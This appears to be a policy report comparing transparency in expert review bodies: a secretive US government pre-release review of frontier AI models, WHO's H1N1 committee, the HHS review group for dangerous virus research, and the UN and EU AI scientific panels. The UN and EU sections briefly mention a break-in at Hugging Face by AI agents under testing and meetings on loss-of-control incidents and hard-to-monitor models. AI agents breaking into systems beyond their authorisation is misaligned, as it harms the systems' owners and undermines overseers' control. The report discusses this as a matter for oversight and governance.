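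The comparison with export controls is limited because an exporter can look up a computer chip's speed in its specification, but nobody can tell how good a model is at hacking from its design without testing it. A public threshold such as "can break into a well-defended company network without human help" would be clearer than "national security risks", but a developer's tests and the NSA's could still give different results for the same model.

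That is a reason not to expect perfect predictions, but it doesn't justify having no public threshold. With one, a developer that ran its own tests would at least know what the government was worried about and when to ask for a decision, instead of finding out after spending heavily on training.

A developer that knows the threshold could avoid review by staying just below it, but it could also decline the review, since the framework is supposed to be voluntary. And the companies at the August meetings, which had the most models to submit and the most reason to look for loopholes, have already seen the rules.

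### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy accepts that it is reasonable for the government to review frontier models before release. The dispute is over whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions about the process.

| Question | What the public knows | What De Mooy wants published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What makes a model covered? | The order refers to cyber capabilities; leaks suggest a wider and vaguer standard | The types of capability, the standard of evidence and how the NSA director decides |
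| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | A maximum period, after which the developer can release the model by default |
| Who gets early access? | Trusted partners, roughly 100 of them by August | The criteria for choosing them |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | The order has no appeal | A right to written reasons, a way out of restrictions and an appeal to another authority |
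| What will the public be told, and when? | The order requires no public reports | Yearly statistics, summaries for Congress and prompt notice of any restriction |

The default in the second row is the most demanding proposal. If the NSA needed a 31st day to finish testing a worrying model, the developer could release it anyway. De Mooy answers that the government could still restrict the model, but would have to say which law allowed this and why. The directive against Anthropic suggests that officials have such powers and can use them quickly. A default would therefore mainly prevent delays caused by officials not wanting to make a decision.

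De Mooy would also limit the possible outcomes to five. The government could allow the release, allow it with conditions, allow only a limited launch, delay the release for a fixed time to collect more evidence, or restrict it under a specific law. The government would give written reasons for each decision, tied to published standards. The developer would get those reasons with narrow redactions for national security, while the public could learn the outcome and the basis for any restriction.

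If the NSA immediately announced that a model was too good at hacking to release, thieves would know which model to steal. The government may sometimes need to delay notice of a restriction briefly while the developer improves its security. But it could hardly have kept the June suspension secret, because customers worldwide lost access to the models at once.

These rules need a penalty for officials who ignore them. De Mooy proposes requiring an agency that fails to report to notify an inspector general or Congress, and requiring Congress to reapprove the programme if the agency keeps failing to report. The annual statistics alone would let Congress notice some problems. If, for example, 19 of 20 reviews took exactly 30 days, Congress could ask whether the agencies needed all that time.

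Published results would also make the review more useful to companies. De Mooy suggests that letting companies say a model has completed the review could reward them for taking part. But a hospital that heard this from a salesperson today would not know how the model had been tested or whether completing the review meant passing it.

### Companies that have seen the rules

Secret rules may also favour the companies that know them. In the September letter, ARI and its co-signatories warned that sharing a framework only with the largest AI companies could entrench them and disadvantage smaller and open-source labs.

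Suppose a new company spends $20 million a month and plans to launch its first frontier model in June. In May it learns that the model is covered and that it needs secure storage, detailed access logs and limits on its own employees' use of the model. If this delays the launch by two months, the company spends another $40 million without selling anything. A competitor that attended the August meetings could have built the storage and adjusted its schedule months earlier.

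Under the order, the new company could have asked the government whether its model would be covered, but it would have had to know that the question was worth asking. It also couldn't have used the answer when deciding whether to start training.

The harm to open-source labs is less clear. If the framework excludes open models, as Axios reported, these labs avoid the delay and the storage requirements and might gain an advantage over closed competitors. They may still lose out as potential users, because independent and open-source software developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners, according to Protect Democracy. A large software company with early access to a powerful model could find and fix vulnerabilities in its own software before the public release, while the volunteers who maintain a competing program would have to start afterwards.

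Nobody has yet shown that a particular company lost money or customers because it had not seen the framework, and few new companies can afford to build a closed frontier model anyway. But the argument for publishing the rules is persuasive even if few companies were harmed, because publishing them would have little downside. The government has already told some competitors about the rules, so secrecy would keep them only from the other competitors and the public.

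### The White House accord's auditors

Private auditors may soon examine some of the same companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

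The companies may therefore hire the auditors a month before the standards are finished. A company could, for example, choose an auditor experienced in computer security and then find that the standards are mostly about whether managers approved each release. It could also choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. OpenAI chose its own graders for the mathematics Olympiad too, but published the proofs, so others could check the marks. An audit of a company's internal controls depends on evidence that outsiders can't see.

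Neither deadline requires an auditor to publish a report. Publishing the standards and the auditors' names, fees and other work for the same companies would reveal nothing about how a model works. The findings are harder to publish, because a report on a company's weak security could help someone break in. An auditor could immediately publish whether the company had met each standard, then describe the weaknesses once the company had fixed them.

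## Two health committees whose members were kept secret

The people who test AI models for the NSA can stay anonymous, and two health committees have already worked this way. The World Health Organization (WHO) hid the names of nearly all the experts who advised it on the 2009 flu pandemic until it was over. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did not publicly name the members of a group that reviewed funding for research that could make viruses more dangerous. Both agencies wanted to protect their experts, but critics suspected both of hiding something.

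### Advice that triggered vaccine contracts

In April 2009 a new strain of H1N1 influenza reached several countries within days. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, WHO's director-general must consult an Emergency Committee of experts before declaring an international emergency. The committee first met on 25 April, and the director-general, Margaret Chan, followed its advice to declare an emergency, according to WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee*. The committee met eight more times before she ended the emergency on 10 August 2010.

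The committee also advised Chan on WHO's six-phase scale, which described how far a flu virus had spread. On 11 June 2009 she announced Phase 6, a pandemic. The decision was hers, but some governments had already signed vaccine contracts that took effect at Phase 6. If a country had reserved 20 million doses at $8 each (both figures are invented), the announcement would have cost it $160 million.

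WHO named only the committee's chair, the Australian professor John Mackenzie. It wanted to shield the other members from outside pressure. Mackenzie defended this in April 2010, as Intellectual Property Watch's *Committee examines undue influence, coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010) reported. He said that he was the only member whom anyone could have approached, and that nobody had. This was meant to show that secrecy had worked, but it also suggests that there was little lobbying to prevent. (It is one man's account of his own experience, so it can't settle the question.)

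WHO usually named the members of its expert committees once they had finished their work. This delay matters little for a committee that meets for a day, but the H1N1 committee served for more than 15 months. WHO released the names when the committee dissolved, as it had always planned, according to *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma* (Sukkar, 2010). WHO was less secretive about the separate group that advised it on vaccines, and CIDRAP's *BMJ, European group criticize WHO pandemic actions* reported complaints about this inconsistency.

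### Industry ties and the definition of a pandemic

The complaints came from a June 2010 investigation in the BMJ, a medical journal. Cohen and Carter (2010), in *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*, found that key scientists who advised WHO on planning for a flu pandemic had done paid work for drug companies. The companies stood to gain from the guidance these scientists wrote, and WHO had never disclosed the payments. An accompanying editorial, *Conflicts of interest and pandemic flu*, gave the example of an expert who wrote WHO's guidance on antiviral drugs while receiving money from Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu.

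Three of the scientists had declared these ties to industry in other publications, according to CIDRAP's *WHO director replies to BMJ critique of pandemic actions*. But WHO refused to give the BMJ the declarations it held. Readers of the guidance would have had to search medical journals to learn about ties that WHO could have disclosed in the guidance itself.

The investigation's main finding concerned guidance from 2004, not the Emergency Committee's advice in 2009. But WHO had not named the committee's members, so outsiders couldn't check whether they had similar ties. Scientific American's *Flu experts rebut conflict claims* reported that both the BMJ and a parliamentary report for the Council of Europe called the secrecy suspicious. Paul Flynn, the British MP behind the parliamentary report, presented it alongside the BMJ's editor and wrote afterwards that they had "just avoided saying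 it was the Pharmas that did it".

Critics also accused WHO of weakening its definition of a pandemic so that a fairly mild virus would qualify. One of its online documents had described pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness", although the official definition depended only on how far a disease had spread. WHO then edited some of its documents to match, without telling anyone or explaining why.

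If the official definition had applied all along, WHO had corrected a description without changing its criteria. But to someone comparing the old and new versions, WHO seemed to have quietly lowered the standard. A dated note explaining the edit would have taken almost no effort. Publishing criteria protects a body from this accusation only if it publishes a single version and records any changes.

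### The Fineberg review

WHO asked a committee led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, to examine its response. The committee had unrestricted access to internal documents and heard from the BMJ's editor, Flynn and drug company executives. It opened these hearings to the press but discussed its conclusions in private.

Their report, WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), found no evidence that companies had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's decisions or the advice behind them. WHO had also delayed declaring Phase 6 until sustained spread in several regions was undeniable, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was rushing to enrich vaccine manufacturers.

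The reviewers also thought it unfair to judge WHO by what people learnt later. In an early study of 899 hospital patients in Mexico, 58 became critically ill and 41% of those died. In August 2009 a US presidential panel described a possible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The eventual estimate was about 12,000.

This is good evidence that nobody paid for the declaration. It is weaker evidence against subtler influence, because a scientist may come to trust a drug after years of working with its maker, and that trust may not show up in documents or interviews. People also doubted the reviewers' independence. Intellectual Property Watch's *Possible WHO-industry conflict on pandemic flu under investigation* (2010) repeated a complaint about an "incestuous approach" to choosing them.

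Two members of the Emergency Committee, Mackenzie and the aviation doctor Anthony Evans, were initially also on the review committee and had to resign from it. Before WHO released the names in August 2010, the public could have noticed only Mackenzie's double role.

The names were less scandalous than people's speculation about them. Sukkar counted 16 members and advisers, of whom five had past or present ties with the drug industry. Arnold Monto of the University of Michigan had consulted for five companies, earning less than $10,000 from each. Neil Ferguson, an adviser to the committee, had earned less than $7,000 from consulting in 2007. The other three ran or worked in laboratories with industry funding. WHO's list doesn't give the amounts, which could have been much larger than the consulting fees.

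A sixth expert advised the airlines' trade association, which had a stake in any advice about travel. WHO had told the committee's members about one another's interests and decided that none required anyone to withdraw. An outsider who disagreed could say so only after the committee's work had ended.

Fineberg's committee called the secrecy an understandable attempt to protect members, but found that it "paradoxically fed suspicions". The committee recommended that WHO disclose members' identities, experience and relevant relationships when it proposes to appoint them. Members would then serve a probationary period during which the public could comment. WHO would also appoint an ethics officer and publish clear standards for disqualifying someone.

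The reviewers wanted the committee's discussions to stay confidential so that the director-general would get candid advice. They thought this confidentiality made it more important for WHO to be open about how it chose the advisers. They also criticised WHO for consulting only some of the members before it moved from Phase 4 to Phase 5. The public therefore can't learn from a list of names who took part in a particular decision.

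WHO now publishes the names of Emergency Committee members, with summaries of their relevant interests, while they are still serving. It also issues a statement after each meeting, but not a transcript. Amendments to the regulations, which took effect for most countries in September 2025, require the director-general to send governments the committee's composition along with its views. This requirement doesn't extend to informing the public, and it doesn't cover members' interests.

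The amendments also created a category called "pandemic emergency", which depends partly on whether a disease threatens to overwhelm health systems or seriously disrupt society. This makes it clearer that spread alone isn't enough for a disease to qualify. The committee will still have to judge how much disruption is serious.

### The group that reviewed dangerous virus research

The American committee judged experiments. In 2012 two teams of scientists published studies in which they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. Research like this might help people prepare for a pandemic, but an accident or theft could also start one. The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and introduced a new review process in 2017.

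The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the process in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). An agency within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), such as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), first had to decide whether a project it wanted to fund was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Such a pathogen was a germ that was likely to spread uncontrollably and cause serious illness or death, and that someone had made more contagious or harmful. If so, the agency referred the project to a review group of HHS officials.

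The group applied eight published criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, and whether the laboratory could respond quickly to an accident. It then made a recommendation, which the agency did not have to follow. ASPR, the part of HHS that coordinated the group, lists only four projects on its *Research Reviews* page.

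| Referred | Project | Group's conclusion | What NIH funded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | Airborne spread of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | The project, with the changes as conditions |
| 2018 | Spread of bird flu between mammals | Acceptable with changes | The project, with the changes as conditions |
| 2019 | Part of a network of influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | Only the other work |
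| 2024 | Not published | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | Nothing |

The official accounts of the third project differ. GAO reported in 2023 that the group had found it acceptable with extra safety measures, and that NIH then funded a version without the enhanced pathogens. ASPR now reports that the group found the proposed work with enhanced pathogens unacceptable. Both could be true if the group would have accepted only a safer version. Outsiders can't check, because HHS doesn't publish the group's reviews and withholds proposals it decides not to fund.

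NIH apparently never funded enhanced-pathogen work that the group had rejected. Under the reasoning in *Bennett v. Spear*, this suggests that the group's advice had more force than the word "recommendation" implies, although four projects are too few to be sure.

### Reasons for secrecy and scientists' objections

Outside the review process, only a federal advisory board and a few members of Congress knew who was in the group, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*. The group's chair told GAO that confidentiality protected members' privacy and safety and the integrity of the reviews. HHS officials said that staff had received threats because of their perceived involvement in this kind of research. They said the reviews themselves were withheld because publication could reveal scientists' unpublished ideas and because NIH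 wanted reviewers to criticise proposals candidly.

Scientists objected that they couldn't tell whether the group had the right expertise or how it applied its criteria. One biosafety specialist pointed out that safety practices vary widely between laboratories, so it was unclear how the group judged whether a laboratory was safe enough. Even GAO, which works for Congress, said that the lack of transparency impeded its attempt to assess the members' expertise.

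The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023), which knew who the members were, concluded that the group appeared to have appropriate expertise. But it also called for more transparency so that the public would trust the process. The members may well have been excellent choices, in which case secrecy kept HHS from getting credit for choosing them.

A more serious objection was that dangerous projects might never have reached the group. The Washington Post's *Secretive committee on risky virus research should be more open, chair says* (2022) identified at least 18 projects between 2012 and 2020 that appeared to involve this kind of research. NIH had approved eight of them after 2017, but it had referred only one proposal that began after 2017 to the group, along with two older ones. Some of the 18 may have fallen outside the official definition. In a letter, Senator Rick Scott's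 office complained that the process let NIH police itself.

Publishing the members' names would not have answered this objection, because NIH decided which proposals they saw. The vague test for referral was a larger problem. One expert told GAO that "reasonably anticipated" could mean either more likely than not or certain. Under either reading, NIH could keep an experiment with a 30% chance of producing a more contagious virus away from the group. To check whether this was happening, outsiders needed to know how many proposals NIH had screened and why it had not referred some of them.

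Officials close to the process also favoured more openness. The chair was among them, according to a Washington Post headline, and Francis Collins, who led NIH until December 2021, said he was open to naming the members.

### From the 2023 recommendations to the 2026 policy

GAO made fairly modest recommendations in January 2023. It asked HHS to define "reasonably anticipated" and to share non-sensitive information about who took part in the reviews, their expertise and how they worked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that HHS had not carried them out by December 2025.

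Meanwhile, the White House issued a new policy on dangerous pathogens in May 2024. A year later President Trump ordered officials to replace it, and NIH suspended funding for this research in June 2025.

That month NIH required institutions to post the minutes of the local committees that review laboratory safety, and it began publishing the committees' membership itself. The national group handles some of the same risks, but its members remained anonymous.

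GAO also found that HHS agencies were already giving other federal officials some of the information they withheld from the public. For example, NIH told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 projects a year involving certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Totals like this don't identify reviewers or reveal how to make a virus, and some HHS officials were willing to publish them, including how many projects they had turned down because of the risks.

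The U.S. government issued the replacement policy in July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that meets its definition of "dangerous gain-of-function". Agencies had 90 days to set up a single independent body to review projects that might meet that definition. The body must provide its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year on its recommendations. It can leave out details that would endanger security or reveal confidential business information.

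The policy also deals with projects that nobody refers. Researchers must state in writing whether their work might qualify, and the review body will receive all the statements, including the negative ones. It may audit up to a quarter of the negative statements each year. This should catch more missed projects than publishing a list of reviewers would.

Some of the promised openness is still uncertain. The requirement to give the names appears in a section on transparency, but the policy doesn't specify to whom the body must give them, or when. ASPR promises on its page to provide more details about the body later.

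The ban on conflicts may also be difficult to apply. WHO kept experts with industry ties after deciding that their interests were minor, whereas the American policy seems to leave no room for this. If officials count any past grant from a relevant laboratory as a conflict, they will exclude many of the people who understand the experiments. If they count only current payments, they can recruit more easily, but readers will need the declarations to understand what "no conflicts" means. (Research on drug advisers offers better evidence on whether such ties affect votes.)

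### Which reasons held up

Neither committee provides much evidence that naming members leads to harmful lobbying. Fineberg's reviewers found no sign that companies had tried to influence WHO, but most names were secret at the time, so secrecy might have helped prevent it. Secrecy probably kept journalists away more than it did drug companies, which already knew many of the leading flu specialists and had paid some of them.

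The release of the names in August 2010 didn't test the danger either, because there was no longer any advice to influence. WHO's later committees are a better test, because WHO kept naming serving members through COVID-19. Governments then agreed to write the committee's composition into the regulations, which they probably would not have done if naming members had made the committees unworkable.

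The argument that members need secrecy to speak candidly held up better, but it justifies private discussion more than secret membership. In July 2022 WHO's committee on mpox, whose members were public, split nine to six against declaring an emergency. The director-general declared one anyway, and WHO published the arguments on both sides without saying who had made them. The experts were evidently willing to disagree although their names were public, but they might have spoken more freely if they had been anonymous.

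Security was a good reason to hide some details of virus experiments, but it doesn't explain why HHS couldn't publish its reviewers' qualifications or the number of proposals it had screened. The same distinction between sensitive technical details and basic facts about the review process applies to the classified AI tests.

Fear of harassment was the most convincing reason for withholding names, and it became more convincing during the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2021 *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about the disease, and 22% reported threats of physical or sexual violence and 15% reported death threats. That June, two men accosted England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, in a London park. Marc Van Ranst, a virologist who advised the Belgian government, moved to a safe house with his family because an armed soldier was looking for him.

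In the United States, a man went to prison for three years for emailing threats to Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser on the pandemic. The man also threatened Collins, who was nevertheless open to naming the virus reviewers.

These cases show that health advisers can face serious danger, but they do not show that publishing a list of members causes it. Whitty, Fauci and Van Ranst were often on television, and *Nature* surveyed people who had chosen to speak publicly. A reviewer whose name appears only on a government website may attract much less attention. The British government at first withheld the names of its COVID-19 advisory group's members, citing their safety and the risk of lobbying, then published most of the names in May 2020 after weeks of criticism. Several members had become well known by the time of the worst abuse, so it is hard to tell how much of it resulted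 from the list and how much from their media appearances.

Secrecy also gives incomplete protection. The HHS staff were threatened because people thought they were involved in the research, whether or not they were. When the membership list is secret, people who suspect the wrong person can't check it.

Naming members doesn't end suspicion, as the headline about WHO's "links with big pharma" showed. But it let people argue about Monto's actual consulting work instead of imagining what an unnamed committee might be hiding. If a reviewer faces a credible threat, the government could withhold that person's name and publish the others.

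As a more cautious compromise for the virus group, GAO suggested publishing members' qualifications or expertise without requiring their names. Scientists could then check whether the group included a specialist in laboratory safety, but not whether that specialist had worked with the laboratory asking for money.

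## The UN and EU scientific panels on AI

The United Nations and the European Union each have a scientific panel on AI. Both publish their members' names, whereas HHS would not name its virus reviewers. The EU also publishes every member's declaration of interests. The UN collects similar information but doesn't have to publish it. In September 2026 a British newspaper reported that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

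### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the panel's work to non-military AI and gives it 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General had to publish selection criteria, hold an open call and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation, and none could work for the UN.

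UN Secretary-General António Guterres said three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, the Inquirer reported. The Trump administration complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. The complaint has some merit. The selection criteria were public, but no one can tell from criteria such as expertise and geographical balance why the UN chose these 40 people over the other candidates.

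Governments saw the names before they voted. According to the United Nations account of the meeting, Ukraine abstained because the Russian nominee helped to manage a large state-owned bank, which Ukraine's representative called a potential conflict of interest. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists Andrei Neznamov as a managing director at Sberbank. The objection failed, but Ukraine was able to make it before the appointment. Fineberg's committee had wanted WHO's advisers to be open to objection at the same stage.

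The UN panel must publish a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it can add shorter briefs on particular subjects. It can therefore write that safeguards are failing, but not that governments should license frontier models. By the reasoning in *Bennett v. Spear*, the panel doesn't make determinations, because nobody loses money or rights by ignoring it.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also covered jobs, health, human rights and child safety, among other subjects. The next report is due in May 2027. In September 2026 the panel published its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, about the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was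 testing. Members' ties to particular companies matter much more for a brief like this than for a chapter on AI in farming.

### How the UN panel records disagreement

The UN panel's founding resolution has no rule on dissent. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments couldn't agree on detailed procedures and left the panel to write its own. In the equivalent UN bodies on climate and biodiversity, member governments decide such rules and approve the summaries of reports. Their approval protects the reports' political support but gives politicians a say in the wording.

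The UN panel's preliminary report presents a broad consensus and notes that "no member endorses every point". Readers can't tell from this whether one member objected to a sentence about schools or 15 members rejected the central warning. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) asked the panel to set out competing views, explain how it handles minority positions and publish summaries of its meetings.

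The September brief mentions that some experts in the field think AI could plausibly cause human extinction while others consider this highly unlikely, but it does not describe the panel members' own views. WHO's committee on mpox published the arguments on both sides without attributing them to anyone, and the UN panel could do the same without making its discussions public.

### Members' ties to AI companies and their funders

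Candidates for the UN panel must provide "full disclosure of all conflicts of interest", and members must keep this information up to date. A draft by the United Nations (2025) had only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts, but it explicitly covered "actual, potential and perceived" ones, adjectives that the final resolution dropped. The resolution doesn't require the UN to publish what members disclose, and it doesn't specify when a member must withdraw from a piece of work.

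Guterres told the panel's members at the start that their independence was "grounded in conflict-of-interest safeguards", according to the United Nations. But the preliminary report contained no individual declarations of interest, as Tucker and colleagues pointed out. The public therefore could not learn who funded the members. The report did name the panel's own funders, which were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but it did not give amounts or conditions.

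Tucker and colleagues stressed that this wasn't evidence of capture by donors. Their article discloses their own interests in a few lines at the end. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and their publisher, Tech Policy Press, had received a grant from the Omidyar Network.

Two months later, on 25 September, Byline Times published its investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), which reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. No other news organisation appears to have confirmed the findings independently, although the UN's reported acknowledgement makes them more credible.

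Acknowledging a conflict of interest doesn't mean admitting bias. A judge whose sister is suing somebody has a conflict in that case even if the judge would have ruled fairly. It matters more whether the panel's members had told the UN about their ties. If they had, the UN chose not to tell readers, and if they hadn't, they may have broken the resolution. The public can't tell which happened without the declarations.

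Some ties are easy to document because the UN lists members' jobs. Four members work for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, which matches Oweke's count of members employed mainly by big American technology companies. At least three of the four work for businesses that have funded OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, and Google and Salesforce have invested in Anthropic. Ahmed was writing about donors rather than employers, but these jobs are still ties to funders.

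Ties through donors are harder to see and interpret. A researcher may refuse all company money and still depend on a foundation that expects to receive more when AI companies go public. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, described this problem at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in and runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving expects to receive much more money, but that depends on two stock market listings.

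It's unclear which way such a tie would push someone. A donor who owns shares in Anthropic might welcome a harsh report on OpenAI, or might worry that it would lead to rules for both companies. The donor may also fund research on AI's dangers out of sincere concern, in which case the researcher and the donor would have agreed even without the funding.

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argued that the preliminary report's definition of AI reflected the views of Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, who has warned that AI could escape human control. The report describes AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" and doesn't mention the people who design them. The OECD's 2019 definition referred to "human-defined objectives". But Salvaggio's own comparison shows that the OECD removed that phrase in 2023, well before the panel existed, so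 Bengio's influence isn't needed to explain the phrase's absence from the report.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made a similar criticism of the September brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They objected that the brief treated the break-in mainly as a problem with the model, when it should have concentrated on OpenAI's oversight and legal liability. The panel did call neglected cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", but it considered the way companies train AI agents a more serious concern.

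Declarations of interests wouldn't settle this dispute, because it is about scientific judgement and Bengio's views were public long before the appointment. To find out whether those views carried undue weight, outsiders would need to know which alternatives the panel considered and who disagreed.

### The EU panel's rules on independence

The EU's scientific panel has a more direct role in enforcing the law. It advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They serve renewable two-year terms.

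The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the EU panel. The Commission chooses members through an open call with published criteria. If suitable candidates apply, the Commission must normally include one to three people from each EU country and from each of the three other countries in the European Economic Area. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries. The members recommend a chair and vice-chair, whom the Commission appoints.

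During their term, members may not work for or have a contract with a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models if this could affect their independence. Without that condition, the rule might exclude anyone with a ChatGPT subscription. Former employees can serve, and Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, is on the European Commission's list of members. The rule doesn't mention shares, so owning them doesn't automatically make an expert ineligible, but experts must declare any that could appear to compromise their independence.

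The Commission publishes the panel's rules of procedure and its members' names, CVs and declarations. It must also publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's "strategic interests". Votes are not among the items listed for publication. The panel can hold hearings with companies and other interested groups, and the public can learn who took part and what the panel concluded.

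Members of the EU panel sign a promise not to reveal confidential information, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks it. The committees on credit default swaps are less strict and let members describe a deliberation once the vote is public. An EU expert who thinks the panel has overlooked a dangerous model may be unable to publish the evidence.

### Qualified alerts

The EU panel's most important power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. The panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal test for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities required by that test if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it.

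An alert needs the support of more than half of the panel's 60 members. It must identify a contact for the model's provider, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's suspicion. Members can start work on an alert without a request from the Commission.

The AI Office then has two weeks to process the alert, starting only when it considers the alert complete, and it can ask for more information first. It may demand documents from the company, evaluate the model or ask the company to reduce the risk. The Commission can also classify the model as having systemic risk, which adds duties on risk assessment, cybersecurity and the reporting of serious incidents. If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

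If the panel suspects that a new model can help people break into power stations, its members might need the company's test results to be sure. One member, called the rapporteur, can ask the AI Office to request them if at least a third of the panel supports doing so. If the AI Office agrees, only the rapporteur and up to two other members can read the documents. At least 28 of the 31 members voting for an alert would therefore have to rely on their colleagues' judgement of evidence they hadn't seen. This protects the company's secrets well, but it makes the choice of those three people very important.

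The rules on giving reasons are also uneven. The AI Office must give the panel its reasons when it refuses to request documents, but the regulation doesn't require it to explain why it has closed an alert, though closing an alert is surely the more important decision.

The public may not learn that an alert exists, because the regulation doesn't list alerts among the things the Commission must publish. An alert could arguably count as one of the panel's "opinions or recommendations", since the AI Act lists alerting the AI Office among the panel's tasks. The Commission could reply that the regulation deals with alerts separately and provides a secure channel for sending them.

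Publishing an alert immediately might reveal a weakness that criminals could use, or damage a company's reputation over a suspicion that turns out to be wrong. These reasons for delay are temporary, so once the AI Office has acted on the alert or closed it, the Office could publish the date, the type of risk and the outcome, naming the company only if it had found a problem. At a minimum, it could publish the number of alerts each year.

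The panel had apparently issued no alert by early November 2026. The European Commission's page on the panel, updated on 5 November, doesn't mention one, but this is only weak evidence because the Commission might not have announced an alert. The page does report a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which people lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI that improves itself.

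### What members must declare

Both panels require declarations, but they ask different questions.

| | UN panel | EU panel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What members declare | Conflicts of interest, which could be financial, professional or personal | Any interest that could compromise their independence or reasonably appear to |
| Close family | Not mentioned | Any relevant circumstances |
| When they declare it | On nomination, then continuously | On application, before appointment and whenever circumstances change |
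| Who can read it | No duty to publish | Everyone |
| Current work for an AI company | Allowed, with at most two members from one employer | Not allowed if it could affect independence |

An expert whose husband works for Anthropic would clearly have to tell the EU. A candidate for the UN panel might leave the marriage out, having decided that it created no conflict because the couple never discussed work. The UN's rules mention personal interests, which could include the husband's job, but the candidate has to judge whether it "may affect" their impartiality. The EU's test is better because it also covers interests that would merely look bad to a reasonable outsider, and candidates are usually the people least able to judge their own impartiality.

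Bengio belongs to both panels. The UN has no duty to publish his declaration, but anyone can read the one he made to the EU, so keeping the UN declaration private seems to protect little.

Tucker and colleagues explained that international bodies besides WHO also offer models. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of individual declarations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual disclosures confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The UN's AI panel could copy the climate panel without publishing anything private, though outsiders would then have to trust the committee.

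### The shortage of experts without ties

Strict independence would exclude many leading AI researchers, because companies employ many of them and fund much of the research done elsewhere. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended experts with "no direct ties to either industry or government". United Nations University (2025) wanted scientific panels to include insights from the private sector in ways that avoid conflicts of interest.

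In an invented example, 100 people understand how to test frontier models. Fifty work for developers, 30 used to work for them or own shares in them, and 20 have never had any tie to them. A ban on all past and present ties would leave 20 candidates, a ban on current developer employees would leave 50, and the UN's limit of two members per employer would exclude nobody in advance. The strictest rule might also favour people who have never seen how a frontier model is built.

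The EU's experience suggests that a ban on current jobs is workable. Applicants knew the Commission would publish their declarations, and it still filled all 60 places, although nobody can count the experts who decided not to apply. Most members work at universities, and others come from public bodies, independent research groups and civil society.

The ban keeps the people who know most about unreleased models off the panel. The panel can still learn some of what they know by inviting company researchers to its hearings, where they can explain how a model works but not vote on whether it is dangerous. Reading company documents also helps, but a company may not have written down everything its engineers know.

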